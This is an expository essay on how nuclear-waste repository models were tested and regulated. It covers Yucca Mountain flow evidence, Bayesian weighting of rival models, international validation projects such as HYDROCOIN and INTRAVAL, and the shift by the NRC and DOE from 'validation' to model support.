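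The Nevada team also collected water that seeped into one end of the tunnel after the wet winter of 2005. Its ratios were between 680 and 1,110, below the threshold, although the team thought the water had arrived by a fast path. They suggested that earlier rain had already washed most of the bomb-test chlorine out of the thin soil above. If so, a low ratio is poor evidence that water moves slowly.

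Tritium, which the bomb tests also produced, gives some independent support for fast paths. The USGS counted water as modern above 2.0 tritium units and Los Alamos above 1.4, so they disagreed about how many places had modern water. But some samples exceeded both thresholds, with a maximum of 10.3 units.

Despite the dispute, some fast paths probably exist, but their number is unknown. Even a confirmed high chlorine-36 ratio would not show how much water flows through them. The case for a higher average flow also rests on other evidence, so it still holds even though attempts to repeat the chlorine-36 measurements failed.

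### Choosing the rivals and their weights

DOE's analysts ran rival models of Yucca Mountain, but that did not by itself prevent the low estimates. In 1991 and 1993 they compared the standard model with a "weeps" model, in which water flows only through fractures. But in 1991 both models took the total amount of water from the same distribution, which was too low.

Bayesian averaging updates the models' weights by Bayes' rule, so data that are equally likely under every model don't change the weights the analyst chose. Rojas, Feyen and two colleagues (2010) tested how much different kinds of data help, using seven models of an imaginary aquifer. Water levels ruled out the two simplest models but hardly distinguished the other five. Conductivity measurements helped somewhat. Data on groundwater flow and river discharge distinguished the models better and greatly reduced the variance of the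 predictions. This supports Bredehoeft's advice to collect different kinds of data, at least where such data exist.

How well a model fits past data can also be a poor guide to how well it predicts. *Addressing Conceptual Model Uncertainty in the Evaluation of Model Prediction Errors* (Carrera and Pool, 2014) compared models of the Mar del Plata aquifer, which has nearly a century of data. Models based on geological zones and models based on statistical patterns fitted the calibration data about equally well, but the geological ones predicted much better. Weights based only on fit would not have reflected this difference.

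Neuman's version of the method also favours models with fewer parameters when several fit equally well, which is a sensible guard against tuning. But Neuman and Wierenga report that, in virtually all the cases they examined, simpler models did not give the more cautious assessment. For a repository, favouring simplicity could therefore give more weight to a model that understates the danger.

Where analysts can't set the weights from data, they ask experts. DOE drew on expert panels for its 1998 assessment, which used three maps of how much rain soaks into the mountain. Analysts gave the main map a weight of 0.6, a map with a third as much water 0.1, and a map with three times as much 0.3. The weighted average was about 1.5 times the main estimate. They chose the factor of three because anything higher would have contradicted the temperatures measured in the mountain, and they used one-third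 for the low map for symmetry.

The upper limit at least came from a measurement. But all three maps came from the same infiltration model, so the weights covered uncertainty about the amount of water and not about the processes. Experts can also share a wrong concept. In 1990 most project hydrologists accepted the slow account, so a panel of them would probably have given fast fracture flow a low weight, and their agreement would have been weak evidence for the slow account.

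### When the true model is not on the list

A more basic objection is that the weights add up to 1 whether or not the list contains a good model. Suppose the measured data had a one-in-a-million chance under one model and a one-in-a-billion chance under another. Starting from equal weights, Bayes' rule gives the first model a weight of 99.9 percent, even though both fit the data badly. Neuman and Wierenga's step of discarding models that fit badly would remove both models, but it would not remove one that fits today's data and goes wrong 5,000 years from now.

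Neuman and Wierenga accept the limitation, writing that analysts can assess the uncertainty of such predictions "only in a conditional or relative sense", meaning relative to the models and data they have. Enemark and colleagues would like modellers to cover every plausible concept, but agree that nobody can do so in practice. Carrera and Pool add that the result depends heavily on how inventive the modeller is at thinking up alternatives.

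An analyst could set aside some probability for models that nobody has proposed. Suppose the analyst in the worked example puts that probability at 25 percent, the middle of Bredehoeft's range. The chance of travel in under 1,000 years is then

0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × (the chance under the unknown model)

The last term could be anything from 0 to 0.25, so the answer lies somewhere between 7.5 and 32.5 percent. If the list contained only model A, the answer would lie between practically 0 and 25 percent. The calculation can't narrow these ranges, because nobody can work out a travel time from a model that nobody has described. (Bredehoeft's figure is also a doubtful stand-in for the 25 percent, since many surprises would not make the water faster.)

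This is a strong objection to treating the averaged probability as the real one, but not to making the list. Adding one rival to model A raised the calculated risk from 3 in 10 million to 1 in 10, which would matter to anyone deciding whether to build. Geologists had described fast flow through fractures at Yucca Mountain in 1983, and the main trouble there was that the project gave the idea too little weight for a decade, not that nobody had thought of it.

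Batelaan, Enemark and colleagues (2022) say in *A review of conceptual model uncertainty in groundwater research* that groundwater researchers rarely define even one explicit hypothesis and test it with a model, although geologists have been advised for more than a century to work with several rival ones.

Carrera and Pool suggest that traditional validation and peer review may assess uncertainty better than purely statistical methods. If every model on the list predicts roughly the same result and the measurement comes out differently, the test shows that the list is incomplete, which reweighting the models cannot show. Modellers then have to find a new concept. The hydrologist Clifford Voss points out in *The future of hydrogeology* that they usually rework the model until it fits the new data, and then have nothing left to check it against.

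## International projects that tried to validate repository models

A good test of a repository model is to have several teams predict the results of an experiment before they see the measurements, so that they can't adjust their models to fit. The Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate (SKI), then a regulator of Sweden's repositories, organised three international projects between 1981 and 1993 that led up to such a test. Other groups ran similar projects on cracked granite, water chemistry and heated rock. Two more, BIOMOVS and BIOMASS, covered how radionuclides move through soil, crops and animals.

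### From comparing codes to testing models

In INTRACOIN (1981–86), teams mainly checked whether their codes for radionuclide movement solved the equations accurately. When they turned to field data, they found that more than one interpretation could fit the same data, a problem called non-uniqueness. Cole's *Evaluation and Status Report on HYDROCOIN at Midway* (1986) reports that many field sites, especially large ones, allowed "too many interpretations" for validation in the traditional sense.

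HYDROCOIN (1984–90) was a three-level project on groundwater flow. At Level One, teams ran different codes on seven set problems, such as flow from a borehole into cracked rock. The codes mostly agreed on hydraulic head, roughly the height water would rise to in a well. But when the NRC's teams also calculated fluxes and traced the water's paths, they found disagreements between codes that had agreed on head. The paths matter more for a repository, because they help determine how long radionuclides take to reach people.

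Even full agreement between codes can be misleading. One of the seven problems concerned groundwater flowing over a buried salt dome. The organisers had specified that salt should enter the water only by dispersion, a gradual spreading from the dome. The teams represented this by fixing the salt concentration at the boundary, which also let the moving water carry salt away. Konikow, Sanford and Campbell (1997), in *Constant-concentration boundary condition*, corrected the mistake and found that significantly less salt entered the water and that the choice of code made very little difference. Several independent teams had made the same error, so comparing their results couldn't reveal it.

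At Level Two, teams compared models with experiments, including a heater in Cornish granite and a block of fractured gneiss at Chalk River in Canada, and argued about what such comparisons could establish. In a 1985 summary, the project's secretariat wrote that validating a model's physics requires one set of data for calibration and an independent set for testing, and that probably only laboratory experiments could supply both. Field experiments, it wrote, left too much room for interpretation, so they could only build confidence in how people applied models. For example, Nagra's *Inverse modeling of Chalk River block* calibrated models to field measurements of both steady and changing flow.

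Level Three used another seven cases to examine how uncertain inputs affect the results. Its final report, NEA's *The international hydrocoin project*, stresses that a performance assessment should include this kind of analysis.

So the teams had learned a lot about their codes but rather little about whether the models were right. In 1986 some of them already wanted a more conclusive study, and SKI launched INTRAVAL the following year.

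### How INTRAVAL worked

INTRAVAL (1987–93) had 18 test cases, ranging from laboratory experiments on centimetres of rock to field sites and natural analogues. The participants included regulators and the organisations responsible for disposing of the waste. In the first phase, 22 organisations from 12 countries concentrated on laboratory experiments and on identifying the important processes. In the second, 23 organisations from 13 countries used field sites and one natural analogue, a uranium deposit in northern Australia.

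*The International INTRAVAL Project* (Larsson, Pers and colleagues, 2019) summarises the project's second phase and lists ten cases, one of which, Yucca Mountain, never produced a final report. In eight of the other nine, the teams already knew the results when they ran their models and could change the models to improve the fit. The exception was a trench near Las Cruces, New Mexico.

### Predicting the water at Las Cruces

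Scientists dug a trench 26.5 metres long and 6 metres deep in desert soil and measured how well samples from it held and conducted water. They watered plots beside the trench in earlier experiments and gave the modellers the data. The blind test then went as follows:

1. The experimenters watered a strip 12 metres long and 1.2 metres wide at 1.82 centimetres a day for 70 days. From day 29 to day 44 they added tritium as a tracer.
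2. They tracked the water with neutron probes, which detect moisture in the surrounding soil. Just after the watering ended, the probes accounted for the added water to within 1 percent.
3. The modellers received the starting conditions and the watering schedule, and predicted the water content and tritium concentration at set times and places.
4. The organisers released the measurements to teams that had handed in their predictions.

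Five American teams used 14 models, eight of them blind. The other six came from teams that had seen or could have seen the results. The simplest models treated the soil as uniform, while the most detailed divided it into 3,621 zones.

The models reproduced the overall movement of the water and tritium, but none was clearly the best. Models that did well on one measure often did poorly on another. For instance, one team's models were generally better on average water content and another's on average tritium concentration, though the second team had access to the data.

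The models also shared some errors. All but one underestimated how much water passed below 3 metres, and none accurately predicted a dry layer at about that depth. Their predictions of how far the water would spread differed less from one another than from the measurements. The measured water flow lay outside the range of the predictions, although the measured tritium lay within it. Averaging rival models, as Neuman and Wierenga recommend, doesn't correct an error that all of them share.

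Larsson and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about the soil's properties may have mattered more than conceptual differences between the models, even at a site as thoroughly studied as Las Cruces. This may be consistent with Neuman and Wierenga's view that a wrong concept usually does more damage than poor parameter values, because the rival models mostly differed in how they divided up the same soil. That is a smaller difference than the one between flow through pores and flow through cracks.

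Another INTRAVAL experiment, on volcanic tuff from Arizona, shows how large model errors can be in fractured rock. Scientists measured the properties of a block with a single fracture and used them to calculate how water would soak in. The calculated curve had the right shape, but the model overestimated the volume of water in the fracture by a factor of 20 and the distance it advanced by a factor of eight.

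### The chance of accepting a false model

Luis and McLaughlin (1992) used data from Las Cruces to test the hypothesis that a model's error is negligible. In such a test, a statistician can set the chance of rejecting a good model, often at about 5 percent. A regulator has more reason to fear accepting a bad model, but according to the NRC and Swedish staff, Luis and McLaughlin noted that their method can't give the probability of that mistake.

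An invented example shows why. Suppose a model predicts the day on which water will reach a certain depth, and the measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 days. The examiner accepts the model if the prediction and the measurement differ by no more than 20 days. The chance that the model passes depends on how wrong it really is:

| True error of the model | Must match within 20 days | Must match within 10 days | Poorer data (standard deviation 30 days), must match within 60 days |
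|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 68% | 95% |
| 10 days | 84% | 48% | 94% |
| 30 days | 16% | 2% | 84% |
| 50 days | 0.1% | under 0.01% | 63% |

A false model could be wrong by 10 days, 50 days or any other amount, so "the probability of accepting a false model" can't be calculated until someone specifies the size of the error. A stricter rule rejects more bad models, but in this example it also rejects a good one about a third of the time. The NRC and Swedish staff also warn of this danger. Worse measurements make a bad model more likely to pass, even though the chance of rejecting a good one stays the same.

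Bayes' rule requires the probability that a bad model passes the test, which is missing. In the second phase at Las Cruces, the prediction errors didn't follow any clear distribution, so the organisers used graphs and less powerful statistics instead of this kind of test.

### Rival models at Finnsjön

At Finnsjön in central Sweden, nine teams from seven countries modelled tracer tests in a gently sloping zone of fractured rock, whose top lies 100 to 240 metres underground. In one test, hydrologists pumped water from a central borehole and injected 11 tracers into three boreholes around it. In the other, they circulated water between two boreholes and added tracers at the borehole where the water entered the rock. Both times they recorded how each tracer's concentration rose and fell at the pumped borehole.

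None of the teams predicted these results blind, but some calibrated a model on one test and used it to calculate the other. A Japanese team did this and matched the early arrivals well, but not the slow decline that followed. To address the discrepancy, it added a layer in which the water mixed. An American team swapped the roles of the two tests and got reasonable agreement.

The rival models represented the zone as porous rock, as a set of separate channels, or as rock whose properties varied at random. Some had one dimension, and others two or three. All of these approaches reproduced the test results, so the teams could not tell from the data which was right.

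The teams also disagreed about matrix diffusion, in which a dissolved substance soaks from a crack into the pores of the surrounding rock. Two teams considered the same ratio of pore space to crack space, but one concluded that the process was important and the other left it out. Most teams eventually agreed that it had little or no effect in the tests, because pumping had drawn the water through too quickly. Water around a repository would move far more slowly, giving radionuclides much more time to soak into the rock. The tests were therefore a poor guide to how matrix diffusion would work there, where it could delay radionuclides considerably.

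The organisers invited the teams to apply their calibrated models to an imaginary test with natural flow instead of pumping, to find out how much the choice of model mattered. Over 500 metres, predictions of the tracer's peak arrival time from five models ranged from 200 to 1,125 hours, a nearly sixfold difference. Over 1,000 metres, predictions from four models ranged from 400 to 3,600 hours, a ninefold difference.

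Larsson and colleagues describe most of the results as fairly similar, and without the Japanese model the transport times stay within a factor of three. But that model, which gave the longest times, was the one with a mixing layer and strong matrix diffusion. Slower transport would make a repository safer, but the tests couldn't show whether the model was right to predict it.

The Australian uranium deposit provided a test over a much longer period. Two teams calculated that uranium had been moving through the weathered rock there for half a million to a few million years, which agreed reasonably well with independent evidence from the landscape. This is the right timescale for a repository, but the teams had to assume what the climate had been, and they knew the present distribution of uranium before they started.

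### Expert approval at Stripa and fitting in CHEMVAL

The International Stripa Project (1980–92) ran flow and tracer experiments in a disused iron mine in Sweden, and modellers had to predict the results before seeing them. The participants disagreed about what validation meant, so they adopted a working rule that a model was valid for a given use if a group of "knowledgeable/recognized experts" from the member countries found it acceptable.

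The experts considered whether the predictions were of the right order of magnitude and whether the predicted patterns looked reasonable. They also asked whether the approach would be useful at similar sites and whether people could collect the data it needed in a reasonable time. A technical subgroup reviewed their findings and reported to the project's main committee.

This rule is useful because it makes the judgment explicit. The experts judged blind predictions and published their criteria and reasons, which was a better use of expertise than the appeals to confidence that Shrader-Frechette criticised at Yucca Mountain. But requiring only the right order of magnitude is a loose standard, since a travel time of 3,000 years could count as matching one of 10,000. Experts can also share a mistake, as they did at Yucca Mountain.

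INTRAVAL teams analysed another experiment from the same mine, in which researchers lined a tunnel with about 375 plastic sheets to catch the water seeping in and injected tracers into the rock above for nearly two years. About half the water came through 3 percent of the covered area, and tracers from two of the nine injection points never appeared. Teams using quite different models of flow channels reproduced most of the trends, but nobody could explain the missing tracer. Larsson and colleagues found it hard to see how the models could have predicted what was observed.

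CHEMVAL (1987–90) concerned the chemistry that determines how much of a radionuclide dissolves and how it travels. The European Commission and a British inspectorate started the project after groups working on similar problems had got significantly different answers. It had four stages:

- In Stage 1, teams compared codes for chemical equilibrium and found reasonable agreement.
- In Stage 2, they compared the codes with laboratory and field data. The estimates were reliable for three of the four sites, including iron in trench water from Maxey Flats. At the fourth, in Oman, the field data were too inaccurate.
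- In Stage 3, they compared codes that combine chemical reactions with the movement of water, and again found good agreement.
- In Stage 4, they tested these combined codes against experiments, such as one in which neptunium moved through a column of sand.

The teams matched the Stage 4 experiments, but the NRC and Swedish staff noted that they did so "by back fitting rather than by prediction". Read and Broyd, who reported on the project in 1992, therefore did not consider the combined models validated to any extent. Their report partly answers the complaint by Oreskes and colleagues that modellers never report such failures. CHEMVAL provided the least support for the combined models, where a repository assessment needs it most, because radionuclides react with rock and water as they move.

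### From INTRAVAL to pragmatic validation

A committee that reviewed both phases of INTRAVAL concluded that there is no such thing as a "validated model", because validity depends on the site and the use. NRC and Swedish staff write in their summary of the project that the adequacy of predictions about the far distant future "cannot be proven". They think such predictions should rest on scientific reasoning and studies like INTRAVAL's. People who had spent years trying to validate models thus reached a position close to the one Oreskes and colleagues argued for in 1994.

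They also concluded that modellers should run their rival models before an experiment and look for measurements for which the models predict different results, so that the experiment might rule some of them out.

DECOVALEX, which began in 1991, applies a similar approach to heated rock. Hot waste makes the surrounding rock expand, which can open or close cracks and change how water flows. The water also carries heat. Fifteen organisations from eight countries took part in the first stage. The project has continued in four-year phases, and teams now also compare models of whole repositories. *Benchmarking for verification and validation of TH2M simulators* (Kruse, Feierabend and colleagues, 2025) presents results from a current project that compares codes.

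The Swedish waste company SKB runs a task force on groundwater models. In an earlier task, according to SKB, nine teams predicted the results of tracer tests in a single water-bearing feature at Äspö. Task 10 is about validation. Lanyon, Davy and colleagues (2024), in *White paper essays on model validation*, propose "pragmatic validation" for models of fractured rock. Modellers first define what the model is for, which aspects of it are critical, and what results would count as good enough. They then find out which factors most affect the answer, make predictions, compare them with the outcomes and judge the model against its purpose.

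This would remedy the most common failing Rykiel found, which was not stating the requirements. The idea goes back at least to HYDROCOIN's first workshop in October 1984, where Cole records that a DOE team asked that every proposed validation test specify what it would check and how people would judge success.

Stating criteria in advance makes it harder to change them to fit the results, but modellers can still check predictions only over short periods. In one of the Task 10 essays, the chemical engineer Ivars Neretnieks accepts that nobody can predict flow over 100,000 years in detail or with certainty. Neretnieks still thinks that models based on sound science can provide bounding estimates credible enough "to convince the scientific community" that a repository will protect people, which leaves expert acceptance of the model as the final test, as at Stripa.

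## How regulators moved from validation to model support

In 1984 the NRC defined validation as gaining assurance that a model "is a correct representation of the process or system for which it is intended". DOE's 1986 definition, which required a validated model to reflect the behaviour of the real world, was at least as strict. By 1999, staff of the NRC and its Swedish counterpart were treating "validation" and "confidence building" as synonyms.

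The NRC's binding rule had always required less than those definitions did. Part 60, its general rule for repositories, required a developer's models to be "supported" by a suitable combination of field tests, laboratory tests, monitoring data and studies of natural analogues. The law therefore changed less than what regulators officially said such support could achieve.

### The Energy Department's certificate of validity

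In October 1989, a U.S. Department of Energy group of modellers, experimenters and quality-assurance staff drafted a procedure titled *A Validation Methodology for Performance-Assessment Models*. They accepted that nobody could compare predictions with measurements over 10,000 years, so they proposed to document and review how each model was built.

Modellers would list their assumptions, justify each one, and work out how strongly it affected the results. Where an important assumption lacked evidence, experimenters would test it in the laboratory or the field. A committee of outside reviewers, normally no more than six, would then set its own criteria and judge the model. The reviewers could find major flaws, ask for minor corrections, or certify the model as valid for its intended use. They would reassess a certified model as new data came in.

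The group had not decided how far a prediction could differ from a measurement before the model failed validation. It wanted criteria developed soon, partly to find out whether any model could meet them. The DOE managers responsible for licensing would choose the reviewers, but could delegate the choice to an outside body such as the National Academy of Sciences.

A model also could not fail permanently, because its builders would correct the faults and submit it again. Suppose each review has a 20 percent chance of wrongly passing a bad model. If modellers submit the model five times without fixing the fault, and the reviews are independent, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. The true chance could be far lower, because reviewers remember their objections and modellers may fix the fault. Still, reviewers need to be stricter if modellers can resubmit as often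 as they like.

DOE never published the group's recommendations in final form, but they influenced its later requirements, according to the NRC and Swedish staff. By 1998 DOE's quality-assurance rules defined validation as showing that a model is "an acceptable representation" of a process or system. When suitable data were missing, DOE could use other methods, including peer review.

DOE had improved its practice of validation more than its definition of it. Before DOE drilled new boreholes or dug a new tunnel at Yucca Mountain, its modellers predicted what they would find there. These were blind tests in the site's own rock. But the modellers then used the new measurements to recalibrate the model, so each stretch of rock could be used for only one blind test.

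### "Invalid" or "not invalid"

The NRC had meanwhile asked Sandia National Laboratories for advice. In *Approaches for the Validation of Models Used for Performance Assessment*, Davis, Olague and Goodrich (1991) replied that repository models "can never be validated", but they kept the word "validation" for the process of building confidence in a model. Three years later, Oreskes and colleagues attacked the report's standard of adequacy.

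In their scheme, a test can show only that a model is "invalid" or "not invalid". They compared this to a jury's verdict, since an acquittal doesn't prove that the defendant is innocent. Confidence grows as the model passes tests under a wide range of conditions.

The comparison with a trial is right about proof but wrong about who bears the burden of it. A defendant gets the benefit of the doubt, but DOE has to justify its model to get a license. A model that hardly anyone has tested is also "not invalid", so that verdict means little without a record of how hard people tried to refute it.

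Davis and colleagues explained more clearly how to tell a wrong input from a wrong concept. In their example, water carries a tracer through a column of porous material. The simplest model predicts that the concentration at the far end will rise along an S-shaped curve. If the measured curve has the same shape but comes later, one of the inputs is probably wrong and the modeller should measure it again. But if some of the tracer soaks into dead-end pores, the measured curve falls below the S towards the end, and the simplest model can't reproduce it with any choice of inputs.

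They therefore suggested finding the inputs that fit best, subtracting the predictions from the measurements, and looking for a pattern in the differences. Random scatter may be measurement error, but a systematic pattern suggests that the model's structure is wrong. This could expose some of the conceptual errors that calibration hides, but not a process that has no measurable effect for centuries. To check how the model handles changes of climate, Davis and colleagues proposed testing it at a place with similar geology and much wetter weather.

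They also gave a legal reason to test models. In a 1986 case brought by Ohio, a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA had acted arbitrarily in setting sulphur dioxide limits for two power plants, because it had relied on a computer model without checking the predictions at the plants. The precedent doesn't fit a repository exactly, since the EPA could have made those measurements and nobody can measure a dose in the distant future. It is more relevant to the parts of an assessment that DOE could test but doesn't.

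Davis and colleagues left the final judgment to the regulator and called it subjective. They set no pass marks, but said the regulator would consider whether the tests were relevant to the model's use, whether there had been enough of them, how well the model did, and how well its description matched the site.

### Support in proportion to reliance

The NRC and Swedish staff worked on their joint paper for years. Youngblood sent a draft to the NRC's lawyers in February 1993 (*Review and Comment on the Regulatory Aspects*, 1993), and the final version came out in March 1999 as NUREG-1636. It was not formal guidance and contained no numerical criteria.

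Nobody can test the models over the relevant distances and times, so the staff made the support a model needs depend on how much the safety argument relies on it. A developer whose safety argument relies little on a layer of rock can use a weakly supported model of that layer. Each model would need an adequate scientific basis and enough accuracy for its intended use.

Like Oreskes, they used Ptolemy's astronomy to show why accuracy is not enough, since his theory was wrong but still gave fairly good predictions. They applied this to groundwater models, in which a modeller can adjust the number and values of the fitted parameters to match the data as closely as they want.

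Ptolemy's system would have met the goal of accuracy but not the goal of a sound scientific basis. Confidence in a repository model has to depend more on its scientific basis, because nobody can check the accuracy of its long-term predictions.

The staff set out six steps for a developer to follow. They briefly mentioned a Swedish case in which the developer relies on a very stable canister because it is unsure how radionuclides would move through the rock. With some invented figures, the whole procedure might go like this:

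1. The developer states which barriers it relies on. It claims that the canisters will last 100,000 years and claims little for the rock.
2. It sets a goal for each model. The corrosion model needs strong support because nearly everything depends on it. (The staff doubted that anyone could measure validity on a universal scale, and suggested ranking the models or sorting them into two to five categories.)
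3. It gathers the existing evidence, such as earlier corrosion tests on the same metal and the theory behind them.
4. It compares this evidence with the goal. If the evidence is sufficient, the developer documents it and stops.
5. If the evidence falls short, the developer decides whether to change its strategy. It could claim only 10,000 years for the canisters and rely more on the rock to hold back radionuclides. It would then return to the first step, and the model of the rock would need more support.
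6. If it keeps its strategy, it runs more corrosion experiments or studies natural analogues, and then makes the comparison again. If no practical test could supply the missing evidence, it has to change the strategy after all.

This procedure directs money and effort to the models that matter most. It also requires the developer to disclose when it shifts its reliance from one barrier to another. But this shift creates no new evidence, and it helps only if the other barrier's model has better support or can get it. The staff thought most proposed repositories had enough safety margin or redundancy to offer several options, but their flow chart doesn't show what happens if a repository has none left.

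The staff said that modellers may not count a match to the calibration data as a test, and should test linked models together as well as separately. They considered a model's failure at small scales strong evidence against using it at large ones. They also wanted developers to show that their models could account for how the water and chemistry at the site reached their present state, which would make the site its own natural analogue.

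They warned that peer review may be of little use to a regulator unless experiments or other quantitative evidence support the material under review. This standard is stricter than the working rule at Stripa, where a model counted as valid if recognised experts found it acceptable.

### International and Nordic guidance

International bodies also disagreed about whether validation meant testing a model's accuracy or building confidence in it. Taken literally, the International Atomic Energy Agency's 1993 definition rules out validating a model of a whole repository, because the model would have to be acceptably accurate over its conditions of use, which include the distant future.

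In 1991, the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency asked for something broader. As the NRC and Swedish staff summarise it, a good performance assessment brings together all parts of the system, considers the uncertainties, and includes methods for building confidence. Quality assurance, critical peer review and international cooperation contribute to that confidence. A developer can do these things without testing the whole model, and the white paper follows much the same approach.

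The Nordic safety authorities took a middle course in 1993, recommending that models be "validated as far as practicable". This specifies how much testing a developer should do but sets no standard for the results. If the practicable tests are weak, a developer could run all of them and still have a poorly supported model.

### What the NRC made binding

In 2001 the NRC issued a separate rule, Part 63, for Yucca Mountain. According to eCFR's *§ 63.101 Purpose and nature of findings*, DOE will have to rely on complex models "supported by limited data" and may supplement the data with expert judgment. The Commission may also consider factors that the calculated dose doesn't capture, such as how much the barriers differ from one another.

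The requirements for the performance assessment are more specific. DOE must give a technical basis for its models, for example by comparing them with more detailed models "and/or" with laboratory tests, field studies and natural analogues. It must also consider alternative conceptual models that fit the data and current science, and work out how each would affect the repository's performance. This second requirement was an improvement, because hydrologists had criticised analysts for examining only the parameters.

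DOE would struggle to defend a simple model merely by comparing it with a complicated one if neither was based on measurements. The "and/or" alone would allow this, but the NRC also describes the models as based on field and laboratory data.

The treatment of later periods is harder to justify. These requirements apply to the first 10,000 years, and the NRC considers the methods used to meet them "sufficient" for the rest of the million years. In DOE's results, the highest mean dose comes in that later period. If a model needs more support when more depends on its results, one would expect the NRC to require more evidence for the later period, or at least a separate argument that the methods still work. The NRC adopted this provision in March 2009, and it was still in force in July 2026.

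Under the EPA's rule for WIPP, the repository in New Mexico salt, the developer must describe the plausible alternative conceptual models that it seriously considered but rejected, and explain why it rejected them (eCFR, *§ 194.23 Models and computer codes*). It must also have its conceptual models peer reviewed, and the EPA can demand the files and software needed to run its own simulations. At Yucca Mountain, by contrast, DOE must evaluate how the alternatives affect performance. That is more useful than explaining why they were rejected when the data can't show which model is right.

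The NRC's *Yucca Mountain Review Plan, NUREG-1804, Revision 2, Final Report* (2003) is also a staff guide to reviewing DOE's application, and it includes the agency's answers to more than 900 public comments. As in the white paper, DOE must supply more information about matters that are more important to safety. One commenter objected that this would let DOE decide what was important, and therefore how closely the NRC would look. The NRC replied that its own staff would choose the areas needing independent analysis.

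The NRC said that DOE may not use formal expert panels as a substitute for data that it could reasonably have collected. This rules out one of the practices that Shrader-Frechette had criticised at Yucca Mountain.

### Testing after the licence

NRC's *§ 60.140 General requirements* (1983) already required a performance confirmation programme, in which DOE keeps testing the basis of its licence while it builds and fills the repository. The programme was therefore not a late concession to critics of validation.

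eCFR's *§ 63.131 General requirements* requires the programme to show, where practicable, whether conditions underground are within the limits assumed in the licensing review and whether the barriers are working as expected. DOE proposes what to measure, subject to the NRC's approval, and NRC's *§ 63.74 Tests* allows the Commission to require any further tests it considers necessary. The work starts while DOE is still studying the site and ends when the repository closes permanently.

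DOE must keep the waste retrievable until the performance confirmation programme is complete and the Commission has reviewed the results, so a bad result could still lead to the removal of the waste.

The programme would work best for detecting errors that show up early. If far more water dripped into the tunnels than the licence assumed, DOE could measure it and the NRC could act. The programme is much less useful for detecting a form of corrosion that starts after 5,000 years, because decades of monitoring may not reveal it.

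Some commenters on the NRC's March 2002 draft review plan worried that DOE would use the programme to finish site studies it should have completed before applying. The NRC answered that it cannot grant a licence until DOE shows that it meets the requirements, and that the later tests are meant to confirm the assumptions behind that decision.

### Whether the standard fell

An obvious objection is that regulators lowered the standard but kept the reassuring word "validation". The Sandia report has the word in its title, although its main conclusion is that nobody can validate these models. The NRC and Swedish staff called full scientific validation "a practical impossibility" and then set out a "validation strategy". They discussed Konikow and Bredehoeft's warning that the word misleads the public and agreed that care was needed, but kept using the word.

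The usual reply is that a licensing decision needs sufficient grounds, not proof. Ulrich Niederer, whom the staff quote, thought ample evidence that a performance assessment is correct was well worth providing, but that demanding strict proof made no sense. People make other serious decisions on this basis, such as whether to approve a medicine. Refusing a licence for lack of proof would also leave the waste at the surface, where nobody can prove it would be safe either.

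This is a good answer on the standard, especially since the NRC had asked for support rather than proof from the beginning. Part 63 is also more demanding than some related rules. In *U.S. Regulatory Perspectives on Model Testing*, Hill, Munson and Ake, all NRC staff, point out that US regulations don't require extensive testing of the models used to estimate earthquake hazards at nuclear power plants. They say nobody has yet developed a rigorous framework of "model support" for those models, whereas the NRC's reviewers had one for the repository and applied it effectively in 2011.

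The reply does not justify using the word "validated". If officials mean "supported well enough for this decision", they can say so, as the NRC does in Part 63's requirements for the performance assessment. "Model support" is a better term because it leads readers to ask what the support consists of.

"Confidence building" is less satisfactory, because confidence is a state of mind and can grow without new evidence. In 1992, Neuman described validation as gradually building confidence among scientists, and through them among the public. He wanted careful tests to produce that confidence, but agreement and familiarity can produce it too. Niederer, following the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, argued that a theory counts as proven largely because experts agree on it. The NRC and Swedish staff warned that a mistaken popular opinion could then become scientific "truth". At Yucca Mountain, most project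 hydrologists had for years accepted the view that water moved slowly.

The objection is also right that nobody specified how much support is enough. The staff wrote that the level adequate for licensing "remains to be defined". A single threshold for every model would be arbitrary, but a developer could still set one for a particular test, such as the largest acceptable error in predicted seepage.

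### Whether confidence building can fail

Confidence building can end in a negative verdict on a single model. Davis and colleagues use the category "invalid" for such models, and the scientists who reported on CHEMVAL declined to call its combined models validated even though the models matched the experiments.

It is much less clear that the process can end in a finding of no confidence in a whole repository. In DOE's 1989 draft and in the white paper, every failure leads to more research, a revised model or a different mix of barriers. Each is a sensible response to a particular failure, but a developer who can always choose one of them never has to conclude that the site is unsuitable. The name of the process also suggests that confidence will only increase.

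The steps that the developer follows would not produce a finding of no confidence, but the NRC can legally make one when it decides on the application. Its draft review plan had said that staff would "resolve" issues, and a commenter suspected that this meant resolving them in favour of a licence. The NRC changed the wording and pointed out that it has the authority to deny an application.

The developer and regulator could make failure a real possibility earlier by agreeing, before each important test, which result would count against the model and how many revisions they would allow. The NRC and Swedish staff came close to this when they suggested that the two sides might agree on how much validation each model needs and how to achieve it, but they did not suggest agreeing on what would happen if the developer couldn't achieve it.

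## What official reviewers found in the Yucca Mountain assessment

One official reviewer, the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board (2002), gave the whole Yucca Mountain assessment a poor rating, although it had no power to stop the project. On 24 January 2002 it wrote to Congress and the energy secretary that the technical basis for DOE's performance estimates was "weak to moderate at this time". Two weeks earlier, the secretary had told Nevada that he intended to recommend the site to the president.

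The president appoints the Board's 11 part-time members, all scientists and engineers, from a list drawn up by the National Academy of Sciences. The Board had followed DOE's work since 1989. By its count, the assessment linked about 50 models and submodels and about 1,000 parameters.

### Ten questions and a three-point scale

The Board divided DOE's work into 11 areas. Ten of them followed the chain from water entering the mountain to radionuclides in food, and the last covered earthquakes and volcanic activity. In each area the members asked:

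1. Do the models, and the links between them, have a sound basis?
2. Has DOE described the uncertainties and the deliberately pessimistic assumptions accurately?
3. Has it gathered enough data, by suitable methods?
4. Has it documented and justified its assumptions and expert judgments?
5. Has it tested the models' predictions?
6. Has it looked for data that could challenge the prevailing interpretation?
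7. Has it evaluated rival conceptual models and explained its choice?
8. Does it have a valid scientific basis for extrapolating over long times or distances?
9. Can people build the repository and the packages so that the barriers work as expected?
10. Has it checked the estimates against evidence that doesn't come from performance assessment?

The members then graded the work as a whole as weak, moderate or strong. They gave no formula for combining the answers, so the grade is a collective judgment. The soundness of the models and the amount of data counted most. DOE did well on some subjects, such as the probability of a volcanic eruption, and badly on others, such as how much water would seep into the tunnels.

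The Board had "limited confidence" in the dose estimates, but said that this was not a verdict on the site. It had found no single fact that automatically ruled out Yucca Mountain, and it took no position on whether the government should go ahead. How much uncertainty to accept was a question for policymakers. The Board thought that further research might show the barriers to be better or worse than DOE's model assumed, so the calculated doses could be too high or too low.

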